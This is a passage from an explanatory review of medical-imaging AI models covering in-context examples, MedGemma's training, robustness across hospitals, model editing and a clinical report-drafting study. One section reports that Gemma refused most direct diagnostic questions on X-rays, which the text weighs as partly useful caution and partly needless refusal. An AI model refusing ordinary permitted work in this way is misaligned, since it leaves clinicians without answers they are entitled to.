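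No hospital could achieve that gain this way, because choosing the right example requires already knowing the diagnosis. The figure also isn't evidence of skill. A program that tossed a coin for each of the 50 prompts would get at least one right answer per patch with probability 1 − 0.5⁵⁰, so it would almost certainly score 77 out of 77 on this measure. The experiment does show that Gemini's answers were unstable. On one patch, 70% of the examples led to the right answer and the rest to the wrong one.

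A usable rule has to choose examples without knowing the new image's correct label. The standard rule is nearest-neighbour selection, which compares embeddings from an image encoder and picks the labelled images with the highest cosine similarity to the new image. CLIP uses the same measure to match images with captions.

Choosing the nearest images as examples works only if the encoder places images with the same disease close together. A general encoder may respond more to the shade of the stain or the brightness of the photograph, so the nearest image can easily have a different diagnosis. With a standard CLIP encoder, nearest-neighbour selection raised accuracy on Camelyon17 by 5.7 points but lowered it on the other three datasets.

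### Training the encoder that chooses

Zhou and colleagues' remedy was to train the encoder on labelled images from the other hospitals in each dataset. They used a class-conditioned contrastive loss, which rewards the encoder for giving similar embeddings to images that share a diagnosis, even if they come from different hospitals:

L_CCI = −E[ log( exp(z · z⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(z · zₖ/τ) ) ]

Here z is the embedding of a training image, z⁺ is the embedding of another image with the same diagnosis, and the sum runs over the images in the comparison, including those with other diagnoses. E is the average over training images, and τ is a constant, which the team set to 1. They added this loss to an ordinary classification loss, which penalises wrong diagnoses.

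Suppose z is a tumour patch, compared with a tumour patch from another hospital and a normal patch from its own hospital. If the encoder mostly captures the stain, z's similarity might be 0.1 to the tumour patch and 0.9 to the normal patch. The fraction inside the logarithm is then e^0.1/(e^0.1 + e^0.9) = 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. If training reverses the two similarities, the fraction rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37.

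With one example, the trained encoder raised Gemini's accuracy by about 8 points over no examples on both Camelyon17 and HAM10000. With seven examples, it raised accuracy by 34.2 points on Camelyon17, to about 88%, and by 16.9 points on HAM10000.

Most of that result came from the CLIP network that the team fine-tuned as a classifier, which gained 32.4 points on Camelyon17 without Gemini. Gemini with selected examples scored only 1.4 points higher, or about six images out of 450, and the team picked that score as the best from prompts with one to seven examples. Gemini added more on HAM10000, where the classifier gained 12.3 points and the examples added another 4.4. On NIH-Chest and COVID, the trained classifier did worse than zero-shot Gemini, and choosing one example with the trained encoder barely helped.

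### What the general model adds

When the nearest images mostly show tumours, a model can score well by repeating their label. To test for this, researchers can choose the diagnosis by a vote over the retrieved images' labels, without a language model. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, using wound photographs in ten classes, such as burns and pressure wounds. They tested models small enough to run on a laptop, so a hospital would not have to send patients' images to an outside company.

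| Method | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 28.0% | 58.0% |
| Ten random examples | 32.4% | 63.6% |
| Ten most similar examples | 70.4% | 86.0% |
| Vote by similar images, no language model | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The vote did as well as the smaller model, so that model's jump from 28.0% to 70.4% is weak evidence of learning. The larger model improved on the vote, getting 62% of the photographs that the vote got wrong right while keeping 96% of the vote's right answers. These tests provide little evidence of how the models would do at new hospitals, because Martvel and colleagues split each dataset at random into examples and test images, so photographs of the same wound could have ended up in both groups.

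The best-known result on tissue slides comes from Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues in *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images*. They used GPT-4V in late 2023. For each possible label, they used Phikon, an image network trained on tissue slides, to choose the examples most similar to the test image. Every label had the same number of examples, so GPT-4V could not succeed by picking the most common label.

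On PatchCamelyon, GPT-4V's accuracy was 60% without examples, 75% with ten random examples of each class and 88.3% with ten similar ones. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The share of normal patches it recognised rose from 20% to 80%, while it still found nearly all the tumours. This fits the mapping-deficiency diagnosis, since the examples seem to have corrected GPT-4V's boundary between normal tissue and tumour. On MHIST, a set of bowel polyp images, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 83.4%.

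With only 60 test images per dataset, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 88.3% runs from 80% to 95%. But GPT-4V made good use of the examples, slightly outperforming small image classifiers that Ferber and colleagues trained on the same 20 images per test case. Similarly, *Assessing Large Multimodal Models for One-Shot Learning and Interpretability* (2025) found that chat models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed conventional image models when each got one labelled image per class.

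That advantage can disappear when more labelled images are available. A vote based on Phikon's embeddings, using the full MHIST training data, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4V given ten examples per class. A laboratory that has Phikon and a few thousand labelled images might do better without GPT-4V. The examples also came from the same datasets as the test images. *Comparative study of advanced reasoning versus baseline large-language models for histopathological diagnosis* (2025) notes that such datasets have consistent staining, patch size and resolution, which vary between real laboratories.

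### When the examples do not match the patients

Before deliberately introducing mismatches between examples and test images, Zhang and colleagues set a baseline by giving GPT-4 and Gemini up to eight examples from the same distribution as the test images. Gemini's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 75.6% on HAM10000 and from 54.3% to 81.3% on CT scans for COVID-19, but both models stayed near 50% on Camelyon17. This test was evidently easier than the team's zero-shot comparison and used fewer labels, because GPT-4 scored 63.4% on NIH-Chest without examples, compared with 9.8% in the zero-shot comparison.

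Examples from a different domain were only marginally worse than matched ones and still clearly beat zero-shot prompting, according to the paper's results section, although its abstract lists domain shift as a weakness of in-context learning. This held for datasets including the CT scans and HAM10000, and it is the most encouraging finding for a hospital that has to borrow examples.

The mix of labels mattered more. When the team changed the eight examples from an even split between the two classes to a 7:1 split, GPT-4's accuracy on the CT scans fell from 54.0% to 44.5%, and Gemini's on chest X-rays fell from 82.8% to 73.2%. But GPT-4 did slightly better on the X-rays with a 6:2 mix than with an even one. Still, a hospital that drew examples at random from its archive would get a very uneven mix for any rare disease. At the 1.2% pneumonia rate in the NIH data, eight random X-rays would contain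 no pneumonia about 91% of the time.

A model can also learn a shortcut from the examples, using the domain of an image to predict its class. Zhang and colleagues tested this by taking all examples of one class from one domain and all examples of the other class from another, then reversing the pairing in the test images. A model that relied only on the domain would get every answer wrong. With eight such examples, Gemini gained 5.9 points over zero-shot on HAM10000, compared with 22.3 points when the examples matched the test images. Accuracy did drop sharply on non-medical images. GPT-4's accuracy on coloured handwritten digits, for example, fell from 89.6% to 49.0% after two misleading examples. A hospital could create the same problem by taking its pneumonia examples from portable machines and its normal ones from an outpatient clinic.

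### Longer prompts and newer models

Jiang and colleagues tested whether hundreds of examples would work better than a handful, using prompts with up to about 2,000 labelled images. With the best number of examples, GPT-4o's score rose from 77% to 90% on Camelyon17 and from 35% to 54% on HAM10000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 71% to 83% on Camelyon17 and from 33% to 56% on HAM10000. These scores are somewhat inflated because the team used the test results to choose the best number of examples.

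Returns also diminish quickly. The team fitted a line to accuracy against log₁₀(N + 1), where N is the number of examples. For Gemini on Camelyon17, the slope was 3 points, so going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add about 3 points. GPT-4o's accuracy often fell sharply with the first examples and recovered only with many more, so a hospital that tried ten could wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. The open models in the study did not benefit at all, though the newer ones in the wound study did.

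Carefully written examples do not always help either. In *SMMILE* (Rabow, Kim and colleagues, 2025), eleven doctors and medical students wrote 111 problems, each with examples meant to teach the task. Across 15 models, the examples raised accuracy by an average of 8 points. GPT-4o improved from 33% to 50%, but the medical model LLaVA-Med fell from 22% to 10%. Seven models did worse with examples than a program that picked one of the example answers at random. A single irrelevant example could lower performance by up to 9.5%, and models did better when the most relevant example came last.

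A language model scored GPT-4o's answers by comparing them with the correct ones. When clinicians graded the answers, GPT-4o scored only 43% with examples in the prompt. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the language model gave too much credit to answers that copied the style of the examples.

More recent general models still have trouble with unusual patients. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) asked about rare anatomy, such as an extra finger or a missing kidney. It gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick one typical and one atypical example before each of 170 questions, but the examples did not close the gap in accuracy between typical and atypical images.

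Selecting examples more carefully may help. *MedICL* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) matches examples by scan type and body part, then checks them before use. On open-ended questions from three public medical question sets, this beat the best zero-shot baseline by 11 to 14 points. The paper also reports that the method is robust to shifted or corrupted collections of examples, which would matter to a hospital whose archive contains wrong labels.

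### Hospitals that supply no examples

A gain from local examples doesn't measure how well the model would perform at a hospital that has none. If a model scores 60% without examples and 88% with them, a hospital that only uploads its images should expect a score closer to 60%. The hospital could borrow examples from elsewhere, and Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows what might happen then, because their examples always came from other sources.

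On Camelyon17, one borrowed example chosen by the trained encoder raised accuracy at all five hospitals, by 6 to 12 points. On the COVID data, average accuracy rose by 1.4 points, but it fell from 62.2% to 39.9% on images from one source and rose from 44.2% to 67.1% on images from the other. On HAM10000, accuracy improved for three sources and fell from 42.2% to 25.2% for the fourth. A new hospital therefore cannot tell from an average gain whether borrowed examples will raise or lower accuracy on its own patients' images.

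To find out, the hospital needs labelled cases of its own, and it cannot use the same cases as both examples and test images. With 100 labelled cases, it might put 20 in the prompt and test on the other 80. If the model were right on 85% of those, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. A test this small could reveal a collapse like the one on the COVID images, but it could not confirm a gain of a few points. The hospital would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model, the examples or the encoder that selects them, since each can change the answers.

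## Training medical models from general ones, and the safety concerns

Further training changes a model's parameters, so staff no longer need to send examples with every case. Outside developers usually start from open models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. For example, LLaVA-Med is based on LLaVA, and Neuro-VL is based on Qwen3-8B.

### How Google turned Gemma 3 into MedGemma

A chat model that accepts images usually has an image encoder, which turns a picture into embeddings, and a language model, which writes the answer. A small network between them converts the embeddings into the form that the language model uses for words.

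MedGemma is Google's medical version of its open general model Gemma 3. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the version with 4 billion parameters. They first gave its image encoder, SigLIP, which matches images with text much as CLIP does, further training on more than 33 million medical images paired with text. About 98% of these were patches of tissue slides, and most of the rest were X-rays, scans, and photographs of skin and retinas. The team kept SigLIP's original web images in the training data and gave the medical data a weight of only 2%, so that the encoder would not get worse at other things.

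The language model then had to learn to read the altered encoder's output. The team continued its training on a mixture that included medical images with text, such as X-rays with radiologists' reports. For a report with words w₁, …, w_T, the usual loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | image, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word the radiologist wrote. A model can lower the loss partly by learning typical report phrases, so a low loss does not guarantee that it uses the image, as Ahmed and colleagues showed for questions and answers.

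A model trained only in this way is better at continuing documents than at answering questions. Developers commonly fix this with instruction tuning, which is further training on questions paired with good answers. Google trained MedGemma with two related methods, distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, MedGemma learned to match a larger "teacher" model's probabilities for each next word, using medical exam questions and about 200,000 new questions written by the teacher. In reinforcement learning, MedGemma responded to prompts that included medical images, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. The team found that reinforcement learning on images generalised better than supervised training on them.

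### Gains over the base model

The table compares MedGemma with the Gemma 3 model of the same size and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model. The chest X-ray scores are F1 averaged over several findings, and the other scores are accuracy. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Source in MedGemma's medical training? | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (X-rays, Stanford) | No | 32.6 | 48.1 | 37.0 |
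| CXR14 (X-rays, NIH) | No | 32.0 | 50.1 | 39.2 |
| MedXpertQA, questions with images | No | 22.3 | 24.4 | 58.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR (X-rays, Boston) | Yes | 81.2 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| Tissue patches | Yes | 37.1 | 69.8 | 42.7 |
| Skin photographs | Yes | 52.5 | 71.8 | 81.0 |
| Retinal photographs | Yes | 14.4 | 64.9 | 27.7 |

The CheXpert and CXR14 results are the best evidence that the gains carry over to other hospitals. Nearly all the chest X-rays in MedGemma's medical training came from Boston, yet its scores rose by 15.5 points on CheXpert, which is from California, and 18.1 points on CXR14, which is from Maryland. The gain on MedXpertQA was only 2.1 points and could be due to chance. The report's abstract gives gains of 2.6% to 10% on "medical multimodal question answering", but these figures match the results on MedXpertQA's text-only questions.

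The table cannot show how much accuracy MedGemma loses outside Boston, because the labels differ as well as the hospitals. MedGemma scored 88.9% on Boston X-rays when radiologists had checked the labels and the testers left out uncertain or unmentioned findings. It scored 40.5% on another Boston sample, where the testers counted such findings as absent. This drop within Boston is larger than the drop from 88.9% in Boston to 48.1% at Stanford.

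A single radiologist also compared MedGemma's written reports with the originals and judged that 81% would have led to the same or a better clinical decision. But the radiologist knew which reports came from the model, and the X-rays were from the Boston collection.

Medical training slightly reduced MedGemma's general ability. MedGemma scored 39.1% on MMLU Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 43.6% for Gemma 3.

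### The case for starting from a general model

A hospital or company that needs a tool for a rare disease may have only a few hundred labelled images, far too few to train a large model from scratch. A medical foundation model lets it start from a network that already distinguishes many kinds of tissue and disease. Sellergren and colleagues demonstrated this with image patches of bowel tissue from a public dataset that MedGemma had not seen. Fine-tuning raised MedGemma's F1 score from 32.8% to 94.5%, close to the 97.3% of a specialised pathology model. A poor score before fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that a model would be a bad starting point.

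A general model can be a useful base even before any medical training. In 2023, researchers froze an open 80-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a general chat model, and trained linear probes on its internal activations for eight tasks in pathology, dermatology, ophthalmology and radiology. On bowel tissue, the probe's F1 was 0.892, compared with 0.764 for a probe on CLIP and 0.877 for a model trained specifically on pathology images. On glaucoma, the probe's AUC was 0.868, compared with 0.716 for CLIP, even though the test patients were from Beijing and the training photographs came from another collection.

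Flamingo also needed few labels. The researchers reported that it kept about 95% of its performance with a tenth of the training data, but this figure overstates how much it retained. In radiology, AUC fell from 0.810 to 0.767. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model kept about 86% of its advantage over guessing. In several tasks, the test images also came from the same collections as the training images. The study is therefore better evidence for fine-tuning general models than for using them at hospitals that contributed no labels.

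Medical data can still improve the starting point. Bouaziz and colleagues trained small image networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them on CheXpert. With a linear probe, a network first trained on unlabelled chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.82 for one first trained on ordinary photographs. The team lacked the records of repeated runs needed to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

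### Fragile answers after medical training

Medical training could leave a model's sensitivity to wording unchanged or increase it. If the training questions follow a few templates, the model may learn to respond to the template as well as to the image.

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, compared Gemma 3 with MedGemma, and LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. They tested the models on four tasks: brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma on skin images and breast cancer on tissue patches. Each task used 100 images, half of which showed the disease. They asked about each image in 12 ways, with the models' randomness switched off.

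Reversing the order of the two answer options raised MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia from 56% to 75%. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that MedGemma found about 6 of the 50 pneumonia cases when "Pneumonia" was option A and about 25 when it was option B, with no false alarms either way. A hospital that happened to use the first order would miss about 19 more cases out of 50.

LLaVA-Med did worse. Its accuracy on pneumonia was exactly 50% with all six wordings in the published breakdown, and its F1 was either 0 or 67%. A program that gave every image the same diagnosis would get these scores, so LLaVA-Med's answers evidently didn't depend on the X-rays.

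The results for Gemma and MedGemma are more mixed than the paper suggests when it concludes that medical fine-tuning gives no consistent advantage. Medical training seems to have changed which prompt wordings led to refusals. When told to answer in one word, MedGemma was right on 68% of images across the four tasks and Gemma on 45%, partly because Gemma refused 22% of the time. Without that instruction, MedGemma's accuracy fell to 36% and its refusals rose from 1% to 38%, while Gemma's results hardly changed. But when asked directly whether an X-ray contained pneumonia, Gemma refused on 84 of 100 images and MedGemma on one.

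Gemma's refusals had some benefit, since it was right on 15 of the 16 X-rays it did judge. Training a model to answer more medical questions may remove useful caution as well as needless refusals.

The team asked each model to describe the image in its own words and had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description. Scores rose on pneumonia and melanoma but stayed near chance on breast tissue, so the question format was not the only problem.

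Defenders of these models can cite *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (Sellergren, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which states that the updated model is not meant for use without clinical fine-tuning. A finished product can also use a fixed prompt, so that doctors never see the worse wording. This answers the concern for a tool that asks one set question about every X-ray, but not for a chat assistant, because doctors will phrase their questions in their own ways.

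### Hospital signatures in the embeddings

An encoder's embeddings can record where an image came from as well as what it shows. A classifier built on them can then use the hospital as a shortcut, as the early pneumonia networks did.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten image encoders for tissue slides. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and then calculated

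robustness index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. A value above 1 means that the embeddings group images more by disease than by centre.

Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. The lowest index the paper highlights is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's embeddings correctly predicted the centre for 99.3% of patches and the cancer type for 83%. The index may understate the differences between encoders, because the team took ten patches from each slide. Two patches from the same slide share both a cancer type and a centre, so they add equally to both counts and pull the index towards 1.

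De Jong and colleagues also tested whether the signature causes errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, when the vote was wrong, checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong cancer type came from. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre, because each of the two cancer types in this analysis had images from five centres. For Phikon-v2, the figure was above 95% for the closest neighbours. The encoder gave patches similar representations because they came from the same centre, and this led to wrong diagnoses.

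A neighbour vote uses the whole embedding, whereas a trained classifier can learn to ignore the parts that encode which hospital an image came from. It will do so only if that helps it fit the training data. Zech and colleagues' experiment with unequal pneumonia rates showed that a network will use the hospital to predict disease if the disease is more common at one hospital than another.

According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 pathology models and found that robustness tended to rise with the amount of training data (a correlation of 0.69), but no model was fully robust. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not remove the drop in performance across centres.

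Bouaziz and colleagues found that removing traces of the data source reduced diagnostic performance on chest X-rays. The method that removed the most also reduced performance the most, while a gentler method removed less and caused a smaller drop. Some loss is likely whenever source and disease are correlated, because the features that reveal one also help predict the other. Their source labels came from folder names, so the size of this trade-off across real hospitals is unknown.

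### Unequal errors between groups of patients

Training can also leave a model less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. If a group contributes few images, the model has little chance to learn how disease looks in that group, and the group has little effect on the average score that developers use to choose between versions.

Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A, for whom a model is right 90% of the time, and 10% to group B, for whom it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 88%. Further training raises accuracy to 92% for group A and lowers it to 65% for group B. Overall accuracy rises to 89.3%, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the version that is worse for group B.

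General models have some of these differences before any medical training. GPT-4V had trouble detecting abnormalities on darker skin, and Haupt and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude raised more false alarms in women than in men. These results don't show whether medical training widens or narrows the gaps.

Hospital signatures are also hard to separate from patient groups. If one hospital treats mostly older patients, an encoder that records which hospital an image came from records age indirectly.

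The obvious response is to train on more varied data. For MedGemma 1.5, Google added about 606,000 chest X-rays from an Indian hospital system, more than twice the number from Boston in the first version. Scores on the American test sets changed little, rising from 48.1% to 48.2% on CheXpert and falling from 50.1% to 48.4% on CXR14. Google had frozen the image encoder, so the Indian X-rays could change only how the language model interpreted the embeddings. These scores also don't measure performance on patients in India, who might have benefited most. To find out whether they did, a developer would have to report results for each patient group separately, with enough sick patients in each for a meaningful comparison.

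### Many products with one base

When companies build products on the same foundation model, the products can all inherit its faults. Suppose a hospital uses two products as a double check, and each misses 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If they tend to miss the same cancers because they share an encoder, together they could miss as many as 10%, in which case the second product would catch no cancers that the first missed.

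Developers have good reasons to build on the same model. Google Research announced a competition in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, open to all developers, with $100,000 in prizes for tools built on MedGemma and its related models. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that pathology foundation models already underlie tools that predict gene activity and survival.

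The evidence for shared faults is indirect. De Jong and colleagues' analysis shows how a weakness in an encoder leads to a wrong diagnosis in a classifier that uses it. It doesn't show how often two commercial products with the same base model fail on the same patient. Measuring that would require running both products on the same cases. Fine-tuning on different data might make their errors less similar.

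Buying a model from a second developer may not avoid the problem. De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders from several developers, and the outputs of all ten strongly reflected which medical centre an image came from. The centres' signatures are in the images themselves, and many developers use similar training methods.

A shared base model also has a safety advantage, because more people test it and a single fix can improve every product built on it. But the fix reaches patients only if each company adopts the new version, which may also behave differently in other ways.

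### When the base model changes

If a company validates a product using one version of a base model and the model's developer then releases another, the validation results may no longer apply, even if the new version is better on average.

MedGemma 1.5 does better than the first 4-billion-parameter version on some tasks and worse on others. Its accuracy in grading diabetic eye disease rose from 64.9% to 76.8%. But its score fell from 72.3% to 59.8% on SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images, and from 73.4% to 67.6% on PubMedQA, a set of written questions about research abstracts. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* describes the losses on SLAKE and another image benchmark as minor, although the SLAKE score fell by 12.5 points.

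Some of the fall on SLAKE may come from differently worded answers rather than worse image reading. Google changed the prompts between versions, and SLAKE's scoring counts words shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses points. Either cause would be a problem for a company whose software depended on short answers in a particular form.

A new version of a model can also be less robust than the old one. Phikon-v2 was meant to improve on Phikon, but de Jong and colleagues measured a robustness index of 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 0.84 for Phikon. A company that upgraded because of better benchmark scores could have made its product more dependent on which laboratory the images came from.

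A new image encoder causes a more immediate problem for classifiers built on embeddings. A linear probe's weights fit the old encoder's embeddings. Another encoder may represent the same tissue with completely different numbers, in which case the old weights are useless and the company has to train the probe again. Google kept MedGemma's encoder unchanged in version 1.5, so products that use only its embeddings didn't need new probes, but any fault in the encoder also remained.

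Developers who use an open model can protect against changes in the model's behaviour by keeping the version they validated. Sellergren and colleagues list the need for a frozen model as a reason to choose MedGemma over a closed model such as Gemini. But the product then also keeps the old version's errors, including those an update would have fixed. A company that upgrades should rerun its tests on the same cases and count how many answers changed from right to wrong. It may also have to follow the rules on changing an approved device.

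### Training data that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot confirm that a test of GPT, Gemini or Claude is external validation, because their developers do not publicly list the hospitals whose images they used for training.

MedGemma is much more open, though not completely. Google lists the medical datasets it used and how many examples each contained, but it describes some sources only in general terms, such as "a large hospital system based in India" for the new chest X-rays. A hospital in India that wanted to validate MedGemma 1.5 could not tell from this description whether its own patients were in the training data.

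Gemma 3 and SigLIP learned from huge collections of web material, and Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to know whether general benchmarks were included. It is also unclear whether the training data included public medical images. The team calls CheXpert and CXR14 unseen, but both collections have been public for years, and copies or excerpts could be on the web. The team also warns that rising scores on old benchmarks may partly reflect leaked test data.

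A new version of a model can be trained on images that were used to test earlier versions. Google added more than 40,000 skin images from the ISIC collections to MedGemma 1.5's training data. These collections overlap with several popular skin benchmarks, so testers should check for shared images before treating a score on one of those benchmarks as independent.

Hospitals can avoid part of this problem by testing a model on images taken after its release. These images cannot be in the training data, although older images from the same scanner, or even of the same patient, could be. The test would still measure how well the model works at that hospital today, but not how well it works at truly unfamiliar hospitals, which a company needs to know before selling a product widely.

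### Do medical models beat general ones?

A medical model usually outperforms the general model it was trained from when both are the same size, as MedGemma did on most of Google's tests. LLaVA-Med is an exception, since it scored 25% on brain tumours in McLaughlin and colleagues' test, against 66% for LLaVA. Whether a small medical model outperforms the largest general ones depends on the task.

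The table shows accuracy or F1 in percent, from Google's own tests. The brain, knee and abdominal scans are complete MRI examinations.

| Test | Source in MedGemma's medical training? | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Yes | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Tissue patches | Yes | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| Brain, knee and abdominal MRI | Yes | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Skin photographs | Yes | 73.5 | 84.0 |
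| CXR14 | No | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| CheXpert | No | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| MedXpertQA, text and images | No | 26.4 | 74.4 |

MedGemma clearly won only on sources that had supplied its medical training data. The models scored about the same on the two sets of chest X-rays from other hospitals, and Gemini did far better on difficult expert questions. MedGemma's advantage therefore seems to come largely from familiarity with particular kinds of data, so it is more valuable to a hospital whose images resemble the training data. The MRI score is also modest in absolute terms, since guessing would score 50% on the evenly split cases.

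General models also improve quickly. On CheXpert, the first MedGemma scored 11 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 3 points higher than MedGemma 1.5. Changes to Google's prompts may account for some of this shift.

Large general models also did best in an independent comparison, *NeuroVLM-Bench*. Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on public MRI and CT images showing brain tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis, other abnormalities or no disease. They dropped weaker models in stages and kept some images for a final test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat made the best diagnoses. MedGemma 1.5 was the most promising open model, but it needed examples in the prompt to approach the scores that several commercial models reached without any. Recognising the type of scan was easy for all the models, but naming the subtype of a disease was much harder.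 Because the images were public, any of the models may have been trained on them.

Medical models did badly on RadLE 2.0, but Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 on brain scans. Both results fit a pattern in which specialised models do better when their training closely matches the test, while large general models are a safer choice for varied or unusual cases. Sellergren and colleagues estimate that the most computationally demanding model in their comparison needed 500 times as much computing as MedGemma 4B, which a hospital can run on its own machines without sending images to a company.

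### Training for robustness across hospitals

If the encoder captures which laboratory an image came from, developers can try to remove that information through further training before anyone builds a model on the encoder. Filiot and colleagues did this by fine-tuning ten pathology encoders. Every encoder improved on a revised robustness index, and the average rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Values on this index are not comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues.

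Their most informative result is for Phikon-v2 on lymph node patches from the five Dutch hospitals that supplied Camelyon17. The team clustered the embeddings without using labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the diagnoses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning lowered the match with the hospitals from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised the match with the diagnoses from 0.00 to 0.67. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning, so what the encoder learned carried over to new laboratories.

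The repaired encoders became more robust without losing accuracy, unlike the models in Bouaziz and colleagues' experiments on X-rays. On a set of 63 slide-level tasks, such as grading tumours, the average score rose from 54.9% to 56.6%. The abstract's claim of a 43% gain in overall performance is misleading because it relies on the models' ranks, and small differences in score can move a model many places. The repair was incomplete. The original Phikon's index on the Dutch slides rose only from 0.01 to 0.24, so developers still need to test each repaired encoder.

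*Robust Pre-Training of Medical Vision-and-Language Models* (Filvantorkaman and Piri, 2026) proposes building robustness into models that combine images and text earlier, during pre-training. Its method, Robust-MMR, hides parts of an image and its text and trains the model to fill them in. It adds penalties that push the model towards similar embeddings across data sources, and others that train it to work when the image or text is missing or damaged.

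The method raised accuracy on altered inputs from 69.1% to 75.6% on the radiology questions in VQA-RAD, and accuracy on data from other domains from 70.3% to 75.2% on a set of captioned images. These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence of how a model would perform at new hospitals. Kahl and colleagues showed that a model's ability to withstand artificial damage to its inputs does not guarantee that it will withstand a real shift, and the higher scores on VQA-RAD may partly reflect better use of the hints in its questions.

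### Editing errors after training

A hospital that finds an error in a model may not want to wait for the next version. Model editing is meant to correct one error at a time without retraining the whole model. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) tested four editing methods on four medical and two general models, using 16,276 questions.

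They judged an edit by three main requirements. It should correct the original error (reliability), leave correct answers unchanged (locality) and correct the same error in similar cases (generality). Suppose a model misses a collapsed lung on one X-ray. A good edit would make it recognise the condition in other patients and on images from other scanners, without teaching it to answer "yes" to questions about a collapsed lung whatever the X-ray shows.

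Two of the methods, LoRA and MEND, change how the whole model calculates its answers. LoRA adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's layers, and MEND uses a second network to predict the change needed. The other two, GRACE and BalancEdit, store each correction separately and apply it only when the model's internal activity for a new case is close enough to its activity for the case that prompted the edit.

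No method did well on every requirement. LoRA was the best at correcting errors and often corrected similar cases, but it damaged many other answers, especially answers to different questions about the same image. The methods that store corrections separately did less damage but corrected fewer similar cases. BalancEdit had the best overall results on most models, but its corrections rarely carried over to images with several findings. All four methods had trouble with follow-up scans of the same patient, where the right answer may have changed.

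Zhu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. In the medical models they examined, the internal representations of different medical concepts all point in nearly the same direction, so a change that moves one concept tends to move others. A stored correction that applies within a wide radius also affects unrelated concepts, while one with a narrow radius misses related cases. The best radius differed greatly between models, so a setting that works for one may fail for another.

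Editing a model can easily introduce more errors than it fixes. An edit that corrects an error in 20 patients a year but breaks 1% of 10,000 previously correct answers would remove 20 errors and add 100. To detect this, a hospital would have to repeat its validation after every edit, so editing would lose much of its speed advantage.

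## Evidence from hospitals, patients and regulators

Researchers choose the images in a benchmark, and usually no doctor acts on the model's answers. A hospital that uses a model can learn how it performs on the actual mix of patients, including the blurred images and mild disease that benchmark designers tend to leave out. It can also learn whether doctors accept, correct or ignore the output, whether follow-up reveals disease that both the doctor and the model missed, and whether results change as scanners, patients and software change. Most studies in working hospitals cover only some of these questions.

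### Drafting X-ray reports at Northwestern

The 2025 study from Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, was prospective, meaning the researchers planned it before collecting the data. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) say they believe it was the first such study of AI-drafted imaging reports in live care. They built a model for the task and trained it on the hospital system's own X-rays and reports. It had about 200 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A draft appeared in the reporting software within seconds, and the radiologist edited and signed it.

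The team compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using the model's drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using it. The average time per report fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the model showed no similar change, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. The averages imply a total saving of about 98 hours, although the published figure is "over 63".

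Reviewers then rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. But only 400 of those reports were AI-assisted. If the drafts caused one extra serious error in every 500 reports, the sample would contain less than one extra error on average, too few to detect.

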